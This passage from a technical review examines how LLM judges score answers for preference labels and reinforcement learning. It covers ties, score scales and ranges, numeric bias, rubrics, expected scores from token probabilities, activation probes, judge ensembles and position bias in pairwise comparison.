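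A group is dropped only after the model has written its answers and the judge has scored them. A developer who wants full batches must also sample replacements. If 24.5% of groups collapse, filling a batch takes about 1.3 times as many groups as it would if none did, and if 69% collapse, it takes 3.2 times as many.

He et al. keep collapsed groups, in which every answer has the same reward, and add invented rewards when computing the mean and standard deviation. For example, adding one reward of 0.5 to eight correct answers with a reward of 1 gives each real answer an advantage of +0.35. This needs no extra model calls, and it raised accuracy in mathematics by 4 to 6 points. The method still doesn't rank the answers, because all eight get the same advantage. Reinforcing them equally is reasonable when a program has verified them, but with a saturated judge it would also reinforce any mistakes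 the judge missed.

Changing the rubric requires more computation. In RACE, an answer update takes 512 judge evaluations and a rubric update takes 1,024. With 500 answer updates and 200 rubric updates, rubric training added 80% to the number of judge evaluations. It didn't require new answers, because it reused the stored pairs.

Training a separate scorer requires labelled examples, and a scorer that ranks answers well may still be a poor reward. Chen and colleagues compare RACE with a previously reported baseline, a model trained on scores from Skywork-RM-V2. Skywork-RM-V2 scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, a test of telling better answers from worse ones, while RACE's rubrics scored 49.2% with the small judge. Yet the model trained on Skywork's scores averaged only 63.5% on the eight benchmarks, the lowest result in the comparison. TraceLift's scorer also depended on the rest of the reward.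 When Han and colleagues removed the uplift and simply added the scorer's output to the test result, the planner solved 51.55% of the programming problems, slightly fewer than with tests alone.

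## Does a finer scale or a rubric spread the scores?

A longer scale can reduce ties. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* compares judges on five-point and ten-point scales. With ten points instead of five, Llama 3 70B's tie share fell from 42.5% to 27.1%. The share of pairs it ranked in the same order as GPT-4 rose from 50.1% to 61.2%, and the share it ranked in the opposite order rose from 7.4% to 11.7%.

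Out of every 100 pairs, about 15 ties became decisions, of which 11 were right and 4 wrong. So 72% of the added decisions were right, compared with 87% of the decisions on the five-point scale. We would expect this drop if the tied pairs were mostly the close ones. All these figures are net, since some pairs may also have switched winners.

| Judge | Ties, five points | Ties, ten points | Added right | Added wrong |
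|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% | 27.1% | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| Selene 70B | 43.8% | 34.0% | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 62.2% | 39.7% | 13.3 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.4% | 27.9% | 12.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.8% | 22.9% | 10.1 | 9.8 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 69.0% | 33.8% | 17.4 | 17.8 |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 60.3% | 30.7% | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 51.8% | 44.2% | 3.2 | 4.4 |

The last two columns are in percentage points. All twelve judges ranked more pairs wrongly on the ten-point scale, and their added decisions were right less often than those they made on the shorter scale. For five judges (the last three in the table, plus Selene 8B and ExaOne3.5 32B), the added decisions were wrong at least as often as right. If a coin toss settles the remaining ties, the ten-point scale raises Llama 3 70B's accuracy by 3.4 points, the largest gain, and lowers ExaOne's by 0.9.

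Sampling noise probably explains much of this. On a longer scale, the random variation in a judge's scores covers more steps, so two equally good answers are less likely to get the same score. Ties fell by roughly half for InternLM and Prometheus with no gain, which suggests that chance decided most of the pairs that were no longer tied.

The judges also left much of the longer scale unused. Measured as before by the inverse of the tie share, Llama 3 70B used the equivalent of 3.7 equally common scores on the ten-point scale, up from 2.4 on the shorter one. The twelve judges ranged from 2.1 to 4.4 on the ten-point scale.

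With Llama 3 70B, a developer who drops ties would get 729 labels from 1,000 pairs instead of 575, but 84% of them would be right instead of 87%. Whether the larger set trains a better model depends on how much the model can learn from the extra, closer pairs.

### Longer scales against human ratings

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with people instead of with GPT-4. Twelve graduate students and six LLM judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 for perfect agreement and falls when two sets of scores differ in level or spread, even if the items are in the same order.

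Agreement between the average judge score and the average human score did not rise or fall steadily as the scale got longer. It was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. On MT-Bench, whose open-ended questions are the closest to ordinary preference data, agreement was highest on 0 to 10 (0.570, against 0.517 and 0.470 on the other two scales). On news summaries, 0 to 10 had the lowest agreement. Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

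Both people and judges could give fractional scores on every scale, and 4.5 out of 5 is as fine a score as 9 out of 10. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the scale's range and provides little evidence about the number of steps. It also measures how closely scores agree in level, which matters for reporting a benchmark score but not for deciding which of two answers is better.

The same judge's scores depended somewhat on which of the three scales it used. Li and colleagues compared each judge's scores across the scales and found an average intraclass correlation of 0.958 on questions about moral choices but only 0.740 on MT-Bench.

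### Favourite numbers

A judge's scores can depend on which numbers label the scale. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) tested five-point scales that differed only in their numbering, from 0–4 up to 3–7. The judges rated the coherence of news summaries that people had also rated. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the judges' ratings and the human ratings, which is 1 if both rank the summaries in the same order.

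| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |

If labels didn't matter, each row would be roughly constant. On the 2–6 scale, the Llama models tended to give a 4 and the smaller Qwen models a 2, the worst possible score. On the 0–4 scale, 2 was again the most likely score from those Qwen models, though it was now the middle score and people most often gave a 3. These Qwen models seem biased towards the numeral 2 whatever it stands for. Other changes to the prompt may matter less. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that reordering the score descriptions or changing the score labels had little effect on most judges' overall distributions.

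*Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces judges' tendency to give certain scores disproportionately often to alignment, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. The researchers had four open models score translations from 0 to 9, using a version of each model from before this training and one from after it. The earlier versions' scores varied widely, while the later versions' scores clustered around 8 for most language pairs, even though the human scores were distributed differently for each pair. The more sharply a model's scores peaked, the worse they tended to match the human scores (a correlation of −0.60). The aligned versions were still usually the better judges, because a wide spread of scores is no use if the model doesn't follow the scoring instructions.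 Of the three remedies the researchers tried, changing the score range worked best, but they had no general rule for choosing a range.

Two other remedies try to subtract the judge's preference for certain numbers. Fujinuma uses a smaller model from the same family, which tends to favour the same numbers, and reduces the weight of scores to which that model assigns high probability. For Qwen2.5 14B, this raised the average correlation over the four ranges from 0.392 to 0.438. Nearly all of the gain came from the two unusual ranges. On the usual 1–5 scale, the correlation barely moved, from 0.468 to 0.470.

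Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure the preference by asking the judge for random numbers. If the judge assigns score $y$ the probability $P(y)$ when it rates an answer and $P_{\text{random}}(y)$ when it picks at random from $n$ scores, the corrected probability is

$$\tilde{P}(y) \propto P(y)\left(\frac{1/n}{P_{\text{random}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

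Suppose a judge with five scores picks 4 in 40% of its random choices, twice the 20% that an even spread would give. With $\lambda = 1$, the correction halves the weight of a 4. The researchers tune $\lambda$ on examples with human scores and then take the expected score.

Averaged over five judges, the Spearman correlation with human ratings rose from 0.344 to 0.380 for summaries and from 0.619 to 0.715 for sentence similarity, though most of the gain in sentence similarity came from one weak judge. For the helpfulness of a model's answers, the task closest to preference labelling, the correlation rose only from 0.130 to 0.138.

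These results come from prompts that put the judging instructions before the request for a random number. Without the instructions, the gains on summaries and sentence similarity were smaller. Asking for a random number may partly measure which numbers the model treats as random-looking. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models practically never pick a multiple of ten when choosing a number from 1 to 100, but this may not hold when they grade an essay.

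### Thirteen ranges

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) varied the range more widely. GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions from six benchmarks and scored its own answers under thirteen ranges, including 0 to 10, 0 to 1,000, −5 to 2 and 0.74 to 1.48. The prompt called for a single number and included no rubric. The researchers converted every score to a 0-to-100 scale and used the 0-to-5 range as the reference.

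On Arena-Hard, the average score fell from 97.4 on the 0–5 range to 93.3 on both 0–10 and 0–100, 89.9 on 0.74–1.48 and 88.3 on 0.3–0.7. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the average stayed within three points of the reference on every range. Across all ranges and benchmarks, 14.2% of individual scores moved by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. About 10% of scores moved by more than 10 points on ordinary ranges such as 0–10 and 0–100, compared with 24% on 0.74–1.48.

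Some of this movement may be ordinary variation between two requests. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) allows for this by reversing which end of the scale means good, converting the scores back, and comparing the resulting disagreement with the disagreement between repeated judgements on an unchanged scale. Reversal also helps to distinguish leniency from a bias towards a particular number, because a lenient judge would switch from 5s to 1s, while a judge biased towards 4 would keep giving 4s.

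A score that changes with the scale isn't necessarily wrong. If a judge gives an answer 5 out of 5 on one scale and 85 out of 100 on another, the second score may reflect a flaw too small to change the first, or the judge may just tend to use the two scales differently.

Kim and colleagues varied the width and the end points separately to find out what causes the movement, this time using 0–100 as the reference. Widening the range from 0.74–1.48 to 0.74–15.74 reduced the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 16.0% to 9.6%. The end points could matter far more than the width.

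| Range | Most frequent score | Share of answers with that score | Scores that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 82.1% | 14.2% |
| 0.74 to 15.74 | 15.74 | 42.0% | 9.6% |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 12.1% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 59.2% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 81.5% |

On the 6.2–7.2 range, the judge usually went no higher than 7.0, which converts to 80 out of 100. An awkward maximum doesn't always cause this, as the 1.3–2.04 range shows. The problem arises when the judge settles on a number well below the maximum of a narrow range.

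This kind of shift may be harmless for preference labels. If every excellent answer gets 7.0 instead of 7.2, the average drops but the order and the ties stay the same. On the 0-to-5 range, GPT-5-mini gave 78.9% of answers the maximum score, so two answers picked at random from the collection would both score 5 at least 62% of the time. On a range of 0.74 to 8.74, it gave the maximum to 25.6%, but nobody checked whether the newly separated answers were in the right order.

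The available evidence suggests that scores can change a lot without changing the ranking. The judge ranked eight answering models identically under six score ranges, although the 0.74–1.48 range lowered their Arena-Hard averages by 9.8 points. Most of these models were far apart, with averages from 42.3 to 96.4, so this is weak evidence about how the judge would rank two similar answers to one question.

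Among other judges, the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points between the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 ranges was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 88.0% for Gemma 3 4B and 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma still had an 87.5% chance of scoring a correct answer above an incorrect one, counting a tie as half. That figure comes from one scoring setup, so it doesn't show whether any range improved Gemma's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

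Listing every permitted score in the prompt made the awkward ranges behave more like the 0-to-5 range, and so did telling the judge to give the maximum to a perfect answer and the minimum to a completely wrong one. On MATH-500 with the 6.2–7.2 range, the share of scores more than 10 points away from the 0-to-5 result fell from 64.8% to 25.4% with the list and to 3.2% with the instruction. On Arena-Hard it fell much less, from 97.1% to 93.7% with the list and to 71.6% with the instruction.

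Both remedies make scores from different ranges easier to compare, but the second does so by making the judge give the maximum score more often. With it, the judge gave the maximum to 95.4% of answers on MATH-500. That may be right for correct solutions to mathematics problems, but a developer trying to separate good answers from better ones would again have too many answers tied at the maximum.

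### Adding up separate criteria

With a longer scale, the judge gives a finer overall impression. With a rubric, it makes a coarse judgment on each of several criteria, and the results are added up. For the carpet stain, a rubric might give one point each for using a cleaner that is safe for wool, blotting instead of rubbing, testing a hidden patch first and rinsing afterwards. If Q leaves out only the patch test and R includes all four, Q gets 3 and R gets 4, whereas one overall score gave both a 5. Whoever writes the rubric has to think of the patch test, so the judge only has to check for it.

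How well a sum separates answers depends on how hard the criteria are. Suppose a rubric has $m$ yes-or-no criteria and an answer meets each one independently with probability $p$. Two answers then tie with probability

$$T = \sum_{k=0}^{m} \left[\binom{m}{k} p^k (1-p)^{m-k}\right]^2.$$

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Ties, five criteria | Ties, ten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 18% |
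| 80% | 32% | 22% |
| 95% | 64% | 46% |

Ten criteria that nearly every answer meets produce more ties than five that answers meet 80% of the time. A score that adds up criteria therefore also saturates as answers improve, unless someone adds harder criteria. The rubric scores in RACE saturated this way during reinforcement learning.

Real criteria are rarely independent, so ties are more common than in the table. If the judge's overall assessment of a response determines its score on every criterion, most sums will be close to 0 or $m$. The additive rubric of Yuan and colleagues, with its successive levels, has a similar weakness.

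Equal weights can also create ties that shouldn't exist. P recommends hot water, so it loses the point for wool, but it might get the other three points and tie with Q, which omits only the patch test. A larger weight for the wool criterion would separate them, but choosing that weight is another judgement someone has to make in advance.

### Exams with and without the rubric

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested what a rubric adds by removing parts of it. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, wrote six sets of answers to questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then graded all of them. For twelve questions with detailed rubrics, they graded the same answers again with only the official answer, and once more with neither the criteria nor the official answer.

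| What the judges saw | ICC between judges | Change in average score (full marks = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 | reference |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference to agreement between the judges. Removing the official answer as well made them less consistent and more generous, and it narrowed the spread of scores. On the five questions that had clearly separated the six sets of answers, the spread fell to a median of 68% of its original size, compared with 114% when the judges had only the official answer.

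The loss of spread varied by question. A mathematics question and one civics question, which a judge could work out for itself, kept their full spread, while questions that a judge could check only against the official answer kept 30 to 36% of theirs. This fits the earlier explanation that a judge scores generously when it has nothing to compare an answer with. The result is less encouraging for ordinary preference data, which includes questions with no official answer, such as one about a carpet stain.

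On six other questions, which had no published rubric, the ICC was only 0.466, compared with 0.94 or more on the rest. The judges' scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.080 of full marks, about as much as on the questions with detailed rubrics. The ICC was low because the answers' average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.043, against 0.22 to 0.28 elsewhere, so the usual disagreement between judges was large by comparison. Most of these questions asked for free-form writing, so the missing rubric may not be the only cause of the narrow spread.

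Essay scores stayed close together whatever material the judges were given. Even with a 26-level rubric, the six models' essay scores differed by at most 0.04 of full marks. The judges had no official answer to compare the essays with, because the examining board doesn't publish one. The models may have written essays of nearly equal merit, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. Lin couldn't determine which without human markers.

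## Can the judge's probabilities separate answers that its scores tie?

Two answers with the same most likely score can still have different expected scores. The full formula for the expected score is

$$E = \frac{\sum_s s\,P(s)}{\sum_s P(s)},$$

where $s$ runs over the permitted scores and $P(s)$ is the probability that the judge writes $s$. The denominator corrects for the probability that goes to tokens other than scores.

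The judge gives the carpet answer R a probability of 0.90 for a 5 and 0.10 for a 4, so its expected score is 4.9. Another answer with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 also has 5 as its most likely score, but its expected score is 4.55.

Averaging sampled scores at a temperature of 1 estimates the same number but takes much more compute. For the second answer, bringing the standard error of the average down to 0.01 takes about 2,500 samples.

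In 2023, Yang Liu and colleagues introduced G-Eval, an early method that used the expected score. According to a 2025 study of the judgment distribution by Wang and colleagues, Liu's team noted the benefits of the expected score but didn't test it against the most likely score.

### Most of the gain comes from ties

Wang and colleagues ran that test with GPT-4o and three smaller open judges, using scores from 1 to 9. The table shows the judges' accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs with a known preferred answer. A tie earns half a point.

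| Judge | Most likely score | Expected score | Most likely score, after written reasons | Expected score, after written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 64.6% |

Counting pairwise prompts, a second dataset and the separate categories of RewardBench, the average beat the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons.

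When the judges gave no written reasons, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs and Llama's on 35%. On those pairs, the expected score was higher for the preferred answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. Since a tie counts as half credit, breaking these ties should add $0.17 \times (0.72 - 0.50)$, or 3.7 percentage points, for GPT-4o and 6.7 for Llama. The measured gains were 4.0 and 7.1 points, so nearly all of the improvement came from pairs that had tied.

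The new decisions are less reliable than the old ones. The same figures imply that when the most likely scores separated a pair, they were right about 91% of the time for GPT-4o and 84% for Llama. A developer who switches to expected scores gets a label for almost every pair, but more than a quarter of the added labels are wrong.

A longer scale was a poor substitute for using the judges' probabilities. With scores from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs, slightly more than on the nine-point scale, and Llama's tied on 24%. Rounding the expected scores on the long scale to whole numbers left only 3% of GPT-4o's pairs and 7% of Llama's tied. The probabilities therefore separated many answers that had the same most likely score.

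### Penalising a chance of a low score

Expected scores can tie too. The carpet answer Q has probabilities of 0.60 for a 5, 0.35 for a 4 and 0.05 for a 3, which give an expected score of 4.55. The answer with probabilities of 0.55 for a 5 and 0.45 for a 4 has the same expected score, even though it has no chance of a 3.

A risk-averse score subtracts a penalty for outcomes below the average:

$$E - \sqrt{\frac{\sum_s P(s)\,\max(E-s,\,0)^2}{\sum_s P(s)}}.$$

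The penalty is 0.48 for Q and 0.37 for the other answer, so their scores become 4.07 and 4.18. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the penalty raised accuracy on RewardBench by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama. On human preferences from MT-Bench, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered Llama's by 0.1.

A cruder version uses the 1st percentile of the distribution, so even a small chance of a low score determines the result. With Llama on MT-Bench, this reached 79.2%, well above the 71.9% for the most likely score but below the 81.5% for the plain expected score. Giving extra weight to low scores may help a little, but most of the benefit comes from using the distribution instead of only the most likely score.

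### How written reasons narrow the distribution

Asking the judge to write an explanation before scoring removed much of the gain from using expected scores. Leaving out the explanation raised the four judges' accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 points with expected scores, but only 1.4 points with the most likely score.

If $z$ is a justification that the judge might write, the overall probability of a score is

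$$P(s) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(s \mid z).$$

Suppose half of the possible justifications for Q mention the missing patch test and lead to a 4, while the other half omit it and lead to a 5. The average score over all possible justifications is 4.5. But once the judge has written one justification, it puts nearly all of its probability on the matching score, so the expected score is close to either 4 or 5, depending on which justification it wrote.

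The judges' score distributions on RewardBench were narrower with written reasons than without them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama.

Sampling several justifications and averaging their expected scores could restore the lost spread, but it takes as much computation as asking the judge repeatedly. A judge that scores immediately may also miss errors it would have found by writing out its reasons. Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt per setting. The smaller judges generally did better with written reasons when picking the better of two answers. With expected scores, GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points from leaving out the reasons, so the case against written reasons is weak for stronger judges.

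### Choosing the best of 200 answers

Ties are a particular problem when a judge has to find the best of many answers. *ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) sampled 200 answers to each prompt and trained a model on the highest-scoring one. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, at least 19 of the 200 answers must share a score, and that score is often near the top.

The Meta researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B as a judge on 4,000 answers that people had scored. They then used its expected scores, which can be fractional, such as 9.21. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 66.9% with whole-number scores to 84.6% with expected scores. Further training on 20,000 of the judge's own scores raised it to 86.3%.

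The gain of 17.7 points is nearly twice the largest in the table above, perhaps because of how the researchers counted ties. Their untrained baseline, which also gave whole-number scores, reached only 49.2%, slightly worse than guessing. Counting ties as errors could explain that result. If the researchers did this, even picking at random between tied answers would have raised the whole-number results.

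Yasunaga and colleagues left out written reasons because the reasons made little difference to the fine-tuned judge and averaging over several chains of reasoning would have taken a lot of computation.

### TrustJudge's account of lost information

A theorem in *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) states that two distributions with different amounts of uncertainty can have the same most likely score but different expected scores, as in the example with 4.9 and 4.55. The expected score can therefore preserve a difference that the single score loses, but it doesn't always do so, as Q's tie at 4.55 shows.

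TrustJudge has the judge score answers on a longer scale, such as 1 to 100, then converts the expected score to the original scale. It also normalises the score probabilities, which G-Eval's weighting doesn't necessarily do. Without normalisation, the answer at 4.9 would fall to about 4.66 if 5% of the probability went to tokens other than scores, even though the relative probabilities of a 5 and a 4 would be unchanged.

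The printed formula for this step applies the exponential function to the probabilities, which would flatten the distribution and shrink the gap between 4.9 and 4.55 to about 0.14. The formula is probably a mistake, because the accompanying text describes the usual procedure, which starts from logits (the model's raw values before it turns them into probabilities).

The researchers measured how often a judge's scores conflicted with its own pairwise verdicts. The table gives the share of pairs with a conflict.

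| Judge | Single score, 1 to 5 | G-Eval weighting | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% |

G-Eval's weighting alone achieved most of the reduction. The measure favours any method that breaks ties, because it counts equal scores as a conflict whenever the pairwise comparison has a winner. Breaking those ties at random would remove about half of these conflicts without adding any information about the answers.

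A more direct test built preference labels for DPO from the scores, comparing TrustJudge's normalised 100-point scores with ordinary five-point scores. With TrustJudge's scores, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 19.1% to 20.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 16.8% to 18.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. These gains are small for a benchmark of 805 prompts, where an uncorrected win rate near 20% has a margin of error of almost three points. The test also changed both the scale and the way the score was read, so we can't tell which change helped.

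### The probability of "yes" and the judge's activations

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* compares expected scores with two other ways of getting a finer score from the same judge. One asks the judge whether the answer is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The other trains a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the judge's internal activations just before it writes the score. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these activations, with weights learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

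The table gives average accuracy over ten sets of answer pairs. For the ordinary written scores, the researchers broke ties at random. The probes were trained on the Tülu preference data.

| Judge | Written score, 1 to 10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
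| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

Expected scores helped three of the five judges by four to six points. Some of that gain may have come from dropping the written feedback, because the ordinary prompt asked for feedback before the score and the expected-score prompt asked for the score alone.

Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, failed because it didn't follow the new prompts. Qwen3 14B followed them but did worse with expected scores than with written ones, which the researchers attribute to poorly calibrated probabilities. When the judges ranked answers from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts, the correlation between Qwen's ranking and GPT-5-mini's was 0.40 with written scores and −0.15 with expected scores. A probe on Qwen's activations raised the correlation to 0.46, so the activations contained useful information that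 the score probabilities didn't reflect. For Llama 3.3 70B, expected scores raised the correlation from 0.30 to 0.45.

The probabilities of "yes" were mostly close to 0 or 1. Probabilities this extreme can still order two answers, since 0.999 is higher than 0.998, but they are a poor measure of how good an answer is. With Selene, their average correlation with reference ratings was 0.52, compared with 0.64 for expected scores.

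Probes require access to the model's internals and examples to train on, but the examples don't have to come from human annotators. The researchers also trained probes on pairs in which they assumed that a stronger model's answer was better than a weaker model's. These probes did about as well on answer pairs, but for Qwen and Phi-4 they were worse at ranking the 22 answers, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.33 instead of 0.46 and 0.43. The Tülu probes had an advantage in that ranking because the test prompts came from the same collection as their training data.

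### No single best scale

The expected score still depends on the scale that the judge uses. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested six local judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters on tasks including summarisation, dialogue and translation. Each of the five score ranges they tried (1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100) gave the best agreement with human ratings in at least one of the 30 combinations of dataset and judge.

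In most valid runs, expected scores agreed with people better than single scores did. The count excludes runs in which a correlation was undefined, for example because the judge gave every answer the same score. These are the most extreme cases of saturation, where single scores can't separate the answers and expected scores might still help.

Using examples with human scores to choose the scoring setup for each dataset and judge gave an average correlation of 0.187 on new examples. Always using expected scores on a 1-to-10 scale gave 0.181, and on a 1-to-5 scale 0.149. Choosing the best setups in hindsight would have given 0.257, but some of that advantage would be due to luck. A developer without human scores therefore loses little by starting with expected scores on a 1-to-10 scale.

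The averages also conceal something that can matter when several judges score the same answer. On a scale of 1 to 3, a judge split evenly between 1 and 3 has an expected score of 2, and so does a judge that is certain of a 2. JudgeMoE combines the full distributions before taking the average. If judge $j$ gives score $s$ the probability $p_j(s)$ and has weight $\alpha_j$ for the answer in question, the combined probability is

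$$q(s) \propto \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \alpha_j \log p_j(s)\Big),$$

where the temperature $T$ controls how sharply the result peaks. A small network trained on human scores sets the weights.

On the original ten test conditions, this gave an average correlation of 0.383 with human scores, compared with 0.304 for equal weights and 0.341 for the best single judge for each condition. The advantage over the best single judge could be due to chance in those ten conditions, but it was clearer after the researchers added six more.

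Combining judges has limits because they tend to make the same mistakes. The six judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.78. If their errors were equally large, a simple average of all six would reduce the typical error by only about 10%. Multiplying probabilities also lets one bad judge rule out the right score by giving it almost no probability. For translations scored from 1 to 5, the equally weighted pool had a correlation of only 0.002 with human scores, while the best single judge reached 0.141.

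### When the difference is too small to trust

Expected scores require token probabilities, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide. Averaging sampled scores is the obvious fallback.

Probabilities can also be badly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often people would give each score. The expected score is the prediction of the human score with the lowest average squared error if the probabilities match, but it can put answers in the wrong order if they don't. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 5 with probability 0.60 and a 2 with probability 0.40, and gives another a 4 with probability 1. The expected scores are 3.8 and 4.0. A judge with more extreme probabilities might give the first answer 0.69 and 0.31 instead, which raises its expected score to 4.07 and reverses the order. Rescaling the final scores can't correct this, because it leaves their order unchanged.

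The probabilities may themselves be saturated. If a judge gives two answers a 5 with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.989, and a 4 otherwise, their expected scores differ by only 0.01. Expected scores can be informative even when their range is narrow, since those of Selene and Llama 3.3 70B varied little and still ordered answer pairs well. But a gap of 0.01 could easily come from the wording of the prompt. Repeating an identical request doesn't reveal the effect of wording, because it should return practically the same number each time.

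In the 99-point experiment by Wang and colleagues, some pairs of answers had expected scores that rounded to the same whole number, so the two scores differed by less than one point (about 0.04 on a scale of 1 to 5). The preferred answer had the higher expected score in 53% of these pairs for GPT-4o and 61% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o's figure comes from only about 90 pairs and is indistinguishable from guessing, but Llama's comes from about 200 and suggests that even its small gaps carried some information.

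Small score gaps can do more harm in GRPO than in a ranking, because GRPO gives groups with a narrow spread of scores about the same total weight as groups with a wide spread. Replacing tied scores with expected scores could therefore turn groups that had no effect on training into groups that train the model on noise.

As a precaution, a developer can treat two scores as tied when they differ by no more than a set tolerance. Wang and colleagues recommend a small positive tolerance for TrustJudge, though they found that some pairs tied even with a tolerance of zero. A developer could use a sample of pairs with human preferences to find the gap below which the judge does no better than chance, and set the tolerance there. The right value will depend on the judge and the scale, so a tolerance chosen for GPT-4o may discard useful distinctions in Llama's scores.

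## How does the order of two answers change the verdict?

Pairwise comparison uses no rating scale, so verdicts can't bunch at the top of one. But one of the two answers has to come first in the prompt, and the verdict may depend on which.

A judge that samples its verdicts can contradict itself even when the prompt stays the same, so conflicting verdicts after an order swap don't prove position bias on their own. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced three measures that help distinguish position bias from this random variation. Repetition stability is how reliably the judge repeats its verdict on an unchanged prompt. Position consistency is the share of answer pairs for which the judge picks the same winner in both orders. Preference fairness is high if the verdicts that depend on order favour the two positions about equally.

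Suppose two judges each give conflicting verdicts on 20 of 100 pairs after the answers swap order. On those 20 pairs, the first judge always picks the answer shown first. The second judge picks the answer shown first both times on 10 pairs and the answer shown second both times on the other 10. Both have a position consistency of 80%, but only the first judge favours a position overall. If the second judge also changes 20 verdicts when it sees the pairs again in the same order, the order may have no effect on it.

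### Position bias as a shift in log-odds

Zhang and colleagues describe position bias with a simple model, which is part of their BayesJudge method. It uses the log-odds of A over B, the logarithm of the probability that the judge picks A divided by the probability that it picks B. The log-odds are

$$\ell_1 = 2\theta + 2b \ \text{ (A shown first)}, \qquad \ell_2 = 2\theta - 2b \ \text{ (A shown second)}.$$

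Here $\theta$ is the judge's preference for A regardless of order, and $b$ is its position bias, which is positive when the judge favours the answer shown first and negative when it favours the second. If the judge can also call a tie, the probability of a tie cancels out, since the log-odds compare only A and B.

The function $\sigma$ from the Bradley-Terry model turns log-odds into probabilities. When $b = 0.5$, the judge picks A over B with these probabilities.

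| Pair | No bias | A shown first | A shown second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, $\theta = 0.2$ | 60% | 80% | 35% |
| Clear, $\theta = 1$ | 88% | 95% | 73% |

The same bias changes the likely winner of the close pair but not of the clear one. In general, the likely winner depends on the order whenever $\theta$ lies between $-b$ and $b$. Position bias should therefore change few verdicts between the hot-water answer P and a sound answer, but many between the similar answers Q and R.

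The model also shows why one order isn't enough to measure the bias. If the judge picks A 80% of the time when A comes first, its log-odds are 1.4, so $\theta + b = 0.7$. That fits a judge with a real preference for A and no position bias ($\theta = 0.7$, $b = 0$). It fits a judge that finds the answers equal and favours the first position ($\theta = 0$, $b = 0.7$) just as well. More requests in the same order don't help. The reverse order supplies the second equation, and then

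$$\theta = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2}{4}, \qquad b = \frac{\ell_1 - \ell_2}{4}.$$

For the close pair, the log-odds are 1.4 and −0.6, which give back 0.2 and 0.5.

### How often would the verdict have changed anyway?

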